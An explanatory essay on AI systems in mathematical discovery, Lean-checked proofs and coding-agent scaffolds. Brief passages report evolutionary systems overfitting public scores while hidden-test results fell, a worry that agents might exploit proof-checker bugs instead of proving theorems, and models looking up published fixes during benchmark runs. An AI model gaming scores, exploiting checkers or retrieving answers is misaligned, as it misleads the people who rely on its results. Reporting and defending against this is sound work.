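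One problem given to FunSearch concerned cap sets, which the card game Set illustrates. Each card has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards containing no such triple. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be when the cards have more features. For eight features, FunSearch found one of 512 cards, a record at the time. Its language model wrote a short function rather than a list of the cards. The function gave every possible card a priority, and a fixed program then went through the cards in that order and added each one that didn't complete a set with cards already chosen. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

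AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can change entire files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Google Cloud credits it with a scheduling method that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and with faster code that cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

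### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method uses four multiplications for each of the 16 entries in the answer, or 64 in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years nobody found a method of this kind that needed fewer and worked for ordinary or complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48, using complex numbers.

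The method saves only one multiplication, but it also works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. For large matrices of size *n*, the number of multiplications then grows as *n* to the power 2.792 instead of 2.807.

Every method of this kind forms weighted sums of the entries in each matrix, multiplies pairs of these sums, and adds up the products with further weights. Finding a method with 48 multiplications means finding weights that always give exactly the right answer. Novikov and colleagues started AlphaEvolve with a standard program that gradually adjusts such weights to reduce the error. They scored each new version of the program by the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts.

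Over 15 successive changes, the language models added random noise to help the search program escape from dead ends and a penalty that pushed the weights toward multiples of one half. The scoring function rounded the weights to such multiples before testing them, so a nearly correct method could not pass. The improved program found the method with 48 multiplications.

*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) has since improved the result with a version that needs no complex numbers. It uses 48 multiplications and 204 simpler operations, but the paper does not claim that the method runs faster on real computers. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to lower the best proven upper bound on how fast the number of operations must grow as matrices get larger. Its final check used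 exact fractions, so rounding errors could not produce a false record.

### What happens without the evolution or with a weaker model

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests of FunSearch with parts removed. The task was to find a full-sized "admissible set", a structure from which mathematicians can build large cap sets. Each version had five runs of up to about 2.5 million programs.

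| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single population | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, only the starting prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No fixed program around the model's function | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, a weaker model | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

With five runs each, the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance, so the sizes of the sets are more informative. StarCoder's runs still found sets large enough to improve on the previous record for cap sets. Removing the evolution or the fixed program made the results much worse, and random changes were still far behind after more than 50 million programs.

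Later work with stronger models suggests that the evolution contributes much less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. The first simple method repeatedly sent Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt asking for a program and kept the best result. The second worked in rounds and showed the model some working programs from the previous round, chosen at random regardless of score. The first equaled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second did so on six. The second also equaled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four.

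A better statement of the problem could matter more than any of these methods. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to let the programs search a wider class of functions, all three of their methods reached 0.3482. Stating the problem well still depended on people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

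Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues examined 121 runs of four such systems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On the mathematical problems, much of the later progress came from adjusting numbers in the programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned their constants with a conventional optimizer, using only 24 trials for each. In 13 cases, the tuned program was at least as good as the best program from the whole run.

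Systems that optimize against a scorer sometimes score well without doing the task. Milder versions of this appeared in the programming contests that Pelleriti and colleagues included, where hidden tests decide the final ranking. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public score on at least 30% of the contests. In one contest, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

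The simpler systems still produce new results. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that calls a model once per round and keeps no database of programs. The script broke ten records for packing circles at a total cost of $28. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to improve bounds on how many ones a table of zeros and ones can contain without forming a certain pattern.

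### Rare answers and answers out of reach

In one sense, repeated sampling only ever brings out what the model could already do. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually produce any answer. In practice, it matters how many attempts this takes, which could be a hundred or could be far too many for anyone to run.

Drawing more attempts helped some models but not others. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of the problems even with 10,000 attempts each. Stronger systems also leave some problems unsolved. Iyengar found that none of 175 submitted systems had solved 26 of the 500 problems in a later version of SWE-bench.

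High coverage can also come from luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, gave the right final answer to 57% of the mathematics problems at least once in 10,000 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that when the answer is just a number, a success among so many attempts may be a guess, and proposes counting a problem as solved only if a minimum share of the attempts is right. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats coverage as only one measure of what a model can do.

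Guessing doesn't explain all the right answers, though. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the right answer to a school mathematics problem, and the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, including most of those for problems the model rarely got right. Whether right answers come from guessing is also a question for training on verified answers, since *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models from before such training overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts.

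Search guided by a score can achieve more than independent attempts. If a program needs 15 improvements and the model makes each one in 1% of its attempts, the chance of making all 15 in one attempt is 0.01¹⁵, or one in 10³⁰, which is too small for repeated sampling to succeed in practice. A system that keeps each improvement when it appears needs about 100 attempts per improvement, or 1,500 in total. Real improvements are less regular than this, but the example fits FunSearch, whose model never found the full set from the starting prompt alone.

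A stronger model can make several of these steps at once, which may be why plain sampling did so well for Gideoni and colleagues. An exception was the problem of how many equal balls can touch a central one in eleven dimensions, where AlphaEvolve reached 593 and their methods reached only 438, though AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget. Working in steps has an advantage only if the score rises along the way. A test that only accepts or rejects finished answers gives the same result after 14 improvements as after none, so the model has to make all 15 in one attempt.

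## Computer-checked proofs, from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can partly avoid the problem of tests that judge only finished answers, because they can split a long proof into smaller results, called lemmas, that software can check separately. Most recent AI work in mathematics uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013.

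### How Lean checks a proof

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text, and many refuse to run a program that tries to divide a name by three. Lean's types can also express mathematical statements. A proof is a program whose type is the statement it proves, so checking the proof means checking the program's type. This is a complete theorem:

```
theorem add_nothing (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := rfl
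```

The text before `:=` gives the theorem's name and the statement that *n* + 0 = *n* for every natural number *n*. The proof is `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which means both sides are equal by definition. It needs only the first of the two rules that define addition in Lean: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* + (*m* + 1) is (*n* + *m*) + 1.

The statement 0 + *n* = *n* is just as true, but Lean rejects `rfl` as its proof, because neither rule applies until one knows whether *n* is zero. The proof has to start from zero and show that each case leads to the next. Lean's library already contains that argument, so a new proof can cite it:

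```
theorem nothing_add (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := Nat.zero_add n
```

Longer proofs use commands called tactics, such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", which Lean expands into elementary steps. The software that does this is large and could contain mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that this matters little because the whole expanded proof must pass a check by a small program called the kernel. Other programmers have written their own checkers for the same proofs, so a bug in one would probably not be in the rest.

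Mathlib, a library that volunteers have built since 2017, supplies definitions and already proved theorems. It has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

### What a pass guarantees

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the statement. People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended.

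The Lean blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a claim that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is different from *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and every *n* of at least 3. The claim is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement but would reject any proof of it. Accidentally adding a condition that no number can meet is more dangerous, because the theorem becomes trivially true and an easy proof will pass.

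The code can also prove less than the paper does. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code in around 38 of these cases did not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

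Reading a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the theorem's 26 exceptional cases.

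### Silver at the 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of them. AlphaProof solved three and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one. Their combined score of 28 points was enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

AlphaProof worked inside Lean:

1. People translated the problem into a Lean statement.
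2. Lean listed the goals, meaning whatever remained to be proved.
3. A neural network suggested possible next tactics and estimated how promising the position was.
4. Lean carried out each tactic, and either rejected it or returned the new goals.
5. A search program put more effort into the promising branches until one had no goals left.

For training, DeepMind had a version of its Gemini model translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from each proof that Lean accepted. A bad translation did little harm, because the system could still practice on a mistranslated problem. During the contest, the system also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. It needed up to three days for some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

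AlphaGeometry 2 relied more on its symbolic part. A deduction engine applied fixed geometric rules to a diagram and listed everything that followed. If the engine couldn't complete the proof, a language model suggested an extra point or line. For example, to prove that a triangle with equal sides *AB* and *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*, the model might suggest adding the midpoint *D* of *BC*. The engine can then work out that triangles *ABD* and *ACD* have the same three side lengths, so their angles match. The model was trained on artificial examples because people have written too few formal geometry proofs.

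Marcus welcomed AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in 2024 as proof that neural networks and symbols "can be profitably combined", but objected that human translators were "a kind of cheat on the input". AlphaGeometry 2 supports his strong prescription better, because its rules did most of the deduction, whereas in AlphaProof the network proposed every step and Lean carried it out.

That objection has since lost most of its force. Hales describes how AI systems learned to translate ordinary mathematical papers into Lean. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack oranges, took people about 20 years of work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

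### Gold in 2025 without Lean

At the 2025 olympiad, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Neither used a proof checker while it worked. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's proofs, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's.

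Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, solved the same five problems that year, so a proof checker gave no visible advantage on proofs of this length. The graders were an outside check, but they saw only finished proofs, so they could not have helped the models find them.

The networks may have had some outside help. Deep Think explored several lines of attack in parallel and combined them, which is a form of test-time search. Neither company described its training in enough detail to show whether a proof checker had graded practice answers. Still, the results show that a network can write a few pages of correct, original argument without a symbolic system checking each step. In 2024, the best evidence that AI could reach this level came from hybrid systems.

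### OpenAI's October results and Marcus's complaint

OpenAI produced its 722 papers with what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an internal frontier model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not said how it used Lean. He asked whether the model wrote each complete proof before Lean checked it, or went back and forth with Lean while writing. He thought the system could be a real step toward AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where software can check the answers.

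The complaint is fair, because what we can conclude about the network from the results depends on how Lean was used. If Lean only certified finished proofs, the network found them by itself. If Lean rejected thousands of bad steps during the search, as in AlphaProof, the search depended on both the network and Lean. If Lean graded practice proofs during training, the network might now work well without Lean, but it could not have become so good without that grading.

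More than half of the papers came without Lean code, so OpenAI evidently did not consider a certificate essential. Three of those papers were later withdrawn over a sign error. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. This is what one would expect if Lean works, but the October papers add little to the evidence, because all three withdrawals involved the same kind of mistake and most of the papers had no certificate.

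People who build Lean do not think the models depend on it. After the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally".

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer in a regular way. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, implies that the error in this prediction never grows much faster than √*x*.

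The exact statement concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and its extension to complex numbers *s* for which the sum has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. Each of these zeros adds a kind of wave to the count of primes, and the real part determines how fast the wave grows. At a trillion, a zero with real part 0.6 would produce waves on the scale of *x*^0.6, or about 16 million, while √*x* is only one million.

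On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, 17.

The online guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts:

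1. *A ceiling.* The proof builds certain sums over the primes and shows that they stay below a limit only slightly higher than √*x*. The limit holds at every point from some number *Y* up to *Y*^1.5, and *Y* can be as large as one likes.
2. *No zeros to the right.* A zero with real part above ½ would push the sums through that limit somewhere, so no such zero exists.
3. *No zeros to the left.* The zeros in question lie symmetrically around the line with real part ½. A zero to the left would have a partner to the right, which the second part has ruled out.

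The first part contains nearly all the difficulty. It uses chains of about √*x* theta lifts, which are operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

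They first had to confirm that it proved the right statement. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis: if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had presented this definition more than a year earlier, so it was not written to suit Alpöge's proof. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Experts therefore had far less to read than for the simple groups, although the proof was enormous.

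Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files compiled and that the theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms. He also found that his copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out tampering with the definitions. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the complete proof in 28 minutes. Five files exceeded another checker's step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it.

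This duplication mattered because checkers can have bugs. AI models had become good at finding bugs in 2026, and Breitner recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and the other checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he created a checker, con-leche, to remove the worry. It comes with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. It accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

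On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports that both versions passed his checks. Checking the short one with six kernels took five hours.

People will need much longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it still assumes thirteen steps of the argument, although the Lean proof itself has no gaps. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that this one has not. Wanting insight from mathematics is reasonable, but the lack of it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

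### Who found the argument

The most direct evidence is Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with suggesting that the chains of theta lifts should have about √*x* links, a step he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

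The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November. So the starting material included another company's AI-produced mathematics as well as Alpöge's own ideas.

Neuroskeptic (2026) points out in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that Anthropic has not released the full logs. Without them, nobody outside the company can check this account in detail. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits from an impressive story about Claude. But he admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof and is still learning it. Someone who had devised those parts would hardly need to learn them afterwards, so Claude very probably found them.

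Other mathematicians have trouble assigning credit. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) first compared Alpöge to someone who takes a book containing a proof off a library shelf. When a reader objected that this made Alpöge sound passive, Persiflage agreed and wrote that he did not know how to judge the achievement. An earlier paper on the zeta function divides the credit more explicitly, listing Claude as the author of the argument and its verification and crediting a person, Jarred Sumner, with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

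Neuroskeptic explains that with Lean one can try many approaches and keep the lemmas that pass as stepping stones. A lemma that passes is true, but it may be useless, and Lean doesn't show which lemmas will lead to the final theorem. Claude or Alpöge had to choose them. Lean's contribution is hard to measure because nobody has published how many approaches failed before one worked.

### What Marcus concluded

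In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, published two days after the release, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. His main points were that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work, that it had relied heavily on Lean and Mathlib, and that fields such as medicine have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

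He is right that Alpöge did much more than type in the problem, and nobody has shown that Claude could have found this proof without him. But the model could still have found the hardest steps after guidance at the start, as Alpöge describes. Neuroskeptic had not seen anyone suggest that Alpöge would have succeeded without Claude.

Marcus's description of Lean as a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system" fits AlphaGeometry's deduction engine better. Lean's tactics can fill in routine steps, but here Lean was used mainly to reject mistakes, and it could not have suggested a chain of theta lifts.

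Mathlib contributed mathematics to the proof, but it is hard to say how much. The first version of the proof was about seven times as long as Mathlib, which suggests that Claude had to build a lot that the library lacked. The short version is only about 3% as long as Mathlib, so much of the first version was unnecessary.

The Deep Blue comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue's hardware and software were made for chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers tax questions. Being general-purpose doesn't show that its success in mathematics will carry over to those jobs. Marcus makes a strong point that mathematicians can verify answers formally, while most other professions cannot.

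Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". Both he and Marcus tie the success to testing, but they disagree about how much of the world can be tested. Marcus had contracts, biology and robots in mind, while Yudkowsky's main example was improving AI itself, where a developer can often measure whether a change has worked.

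### How long a proof has to be before it needs a checker

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be far longer than the 2025 olympiad proofs, which may explain why the checker seems necessary for the hypothesis but not for the olympiad. If a model writes each page of a proof without an error 99% of the time, a three-page olympiad proof is right 97% of the time. A grader can also read it in an hour.

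Marcus gives the length of the Riemann proof as 250,000 pages. Even if each page had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about one in 70 billion. Like LeCun's formula, this estimate assumes independent errors that nobody repairs, so it is only an illustration. A mathematician reading 20 pages a day would need 34 years to read the whole proof. Nobody would have had good reason to trust a proof that long without a machine to check it.

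The 76,000-line version makes the checker less essential for trusting the result, because a team of experts could read an argument of that size in ordinary prose. But Sernau and his colleagues produced it by cutting more than 99% of a proof that few people, if any, fully understood. Lean made that practical, because it would have rejected the shorter version if they had removed anything the proof needed.

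## Coding agents: what the model contributes and what the software around it contributes

Programmers rarely prove that their software is correct, as one can prove a theorem in Lean, but they can run it to see whether it works. A coding agent is a language model connected to a programmer's tools, so it can edit a project's files and run the result. The model makes the decisions within a layer of ordinary software, and people disagree about which of the two contributes more to the agent's success.

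### How a coding agent fixes a bug

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, describe the usual routine as a loop of inspecting code, proposing a change, running tests and revising. Suppose a user reports that a calendar program rejects 29 February 2028:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a description of the tools it can use.
2. The model issues a command to search the project for "February". The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next.
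3. The model opens the file that checks dates and finds a table in which February always has 28 days.
4. The model writes a correction that allows a 29th day every four years, and the scaffold changes the file.
5. The model runs the project's tests. One of them fails, because the new code also accepts 29 February 1900, and 1900 was not a leap year.
6. The model reads the error message, corrects the rule and runs the tests again. They pass, and it stops.

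In 7,745 public records of agents at work, Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task.

A scaffold needs little code to support this loop. mini-SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold of about 100 lines, gives the model a single tool, a command line, which it can use to read files, edit them and run programs. If the conversation grows too long for the model, the attempt ends.

Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, adds separate tools for reading and editing files, long instructions, helper agents that the main agent can start, and automatic summaries that shorten long conversations. In tests with one model, Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that Claude Code sent about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

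### Marcus's claim about Claude Code

In April 2026, after the source code of Claude Code had leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the program vindicated hybrid systems. He wrote that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He pointed to a central part of the program, 3,167 lines long, which he described as largely one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. He thought the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized it instantly.

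The leak shows that Claude Code contains a great many explicit rules, as does almost any large program, including a web browser or a payroll system. The number of rules doesn't show how much they help the model, and Marcus gave no scores with and without them. To measure their effect, one can run the same model in a scaffold that lacks them, such as mini-SWE-agent. If the rules are what makes Claude Code better, the model should do clearly worse there.

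The essay also counts running code as symbolic AI, on the grounds that the code then does an important part of the work. Testing that claim requires an experiment in which the model can't run code. Changing the scaffold isn't enough, because a model can run code in mini-SWE-agent too.

### The same model in different scaffolds

METR, an organization that tests AI models, compared scaffolds in February 2026, before Marcus's essay. It mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with about a 50% success rate. METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own. In ReAct, a simple loop, the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions and others rate the proposals.

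METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in Triframe. To see whether chance could explain the differences, it recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of them, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but is not statistically significant. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized their products for their own models, while METR had not tuned its scaffolds to any model family.

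METR considered whether the test was unfair to the commercial products. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. Both products are built mainly for use with a person who checks in, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help, even though there was no user. The comparison is therefore less informative about how useful Claude Code is to a programmer working with it.

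Liu and Han made a larger comparison in October 2026. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source agent with many of Claude Code's features. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people had screened for fairness. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 71% of attempts.

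Claude Code solved on average 0.2 percentage points more tasks than mini-SWE-agent (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2) across four models, each tested on about 400 to 445 tasks. The next table covers four of the seven models and shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each one solved. Where the table gives several numbers, Liu and Han repeated the same run.

| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
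| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

In mini-SWE-agent, replacing the small Qwen model with Opus 5.5 raised the number of solved tasks from about 14 to 37. Moving Opus 5.5 from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code changed that number by at most one.

Agents with similar totals could still solve different tasks. Liu and Han checked this by counting how many of the same 45 tasks changed from solved to unsolved or back. Repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks at the median, and so did switching to another scaffold. Switching to another model changed 26%.

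They also ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier. It solved 34 of the 45 tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the current release, and cost less than half as much. A single run on 45 tasks would easily fail to show a small improvement, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scaffold's rules are the main reason for the agent's success.

The scaffold had a much clearer effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, the costs were within 5% of each other.

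Some pairings of model and scaffold did differ in success rate. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds, apparently because, unlike Claude Code, it did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended in the middle of a response, and 33 of them failed.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found the same mixture of small and occasional larger effects on 642 software tasks. They ran three models in the scaffolds mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling, a weaker model. Scaffolds with more tools were not consistently better. Inkling did best in OpenCode and worst in Pi, and both offer more tools than mini-SWE-agent.

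### Dividing the credit on a leaderboard

Another way to separate model from scaffold is to analyze results that already exist. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, took 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and applied a method from educational testing. It treats each agent as a student and each task as an exam question, and splits the student's ability into parts:

log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pairing − difficulty of the task

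The log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of success, so an even chance corresponds to 0. If an average agent has an even chance on a task, a model that adds 2 and a scaffold that adds 0.5 give log-odds of 2.5, or a 92% chance. The pairing term accounts for scaffolds that suit one model better than another. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in an agent by the company EPAM, but GPT-4o solved only 26% in it, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

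A computer finds the values that best fit all 83,000 task results. Bulut then asks how much of the variance in ability comes from each part. Variance measures how widely the agents differ.

The leaderboard is badly suited to separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's because 93 of its 111 models appear in only one scaffold. When a strong model appears only in its maker's own scaffold, nobody can tell from the results whether the model or the scaffold is responsible. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which ten models and ten scaffolds overlap. He also analyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks on which many more models have been run in several scaffolds. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

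| | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |

The SWE-bench intervals are very wide because they are based on only ten models and ten scaffolds, and the scaffold's share could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. The Terminal-Bench estimates are much more precise and show the same pattern.

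A share of variance can also understate the importance of scaffolds, because variance is a squared quantity. In the overlapping SWE-bench runs, Bulut's figures imply that a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50% chance of success to about 72%, while a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 91%. The model matters more, but the choice between a good scaffold and a poor one would still make a noticeable difference.

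The result depends on which systems are on the leaderboard. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and models improved enormously over that period, which increases the model's share. Teams also chose which model to put in which scaffold, so the analysis can't establish cause and effect. But when Dan and colleagues ran every combination of their three models and three scaffolds, the model explained more of the variation in success than the scaffold did (2.7% against 0.3%). Most of the rest was due to the tasks and to chance.

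These studies are weaker evidence against the first half of Marcus's sentence than against the second. They compare finished models, which may be better because of more computing power, better data or new training methods. So they show that the model contributes most of the difference between agents, but not that the model's improvement came from scaling.

### The jump on CORE-Bench

Changing the scaffold has sometimes made a very large difference to a model's score. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and must get the code running and answer questions about the results. In December 2025 the benchmark's maintainers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code.

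They then raised the 78% to 95% by correcting the grading, without changing the scaffold. The automatic grader had marked eight acceptable answers wrong, and one task was impossible because a dataset had disappeared from the web. The 42% comes from the old grading, so comparing it with the 95% would exaggerate what Claude Code added.

Claude Code did not help every model. Opus 4.1, an earlier model, scored almost ten points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. The maintainers suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

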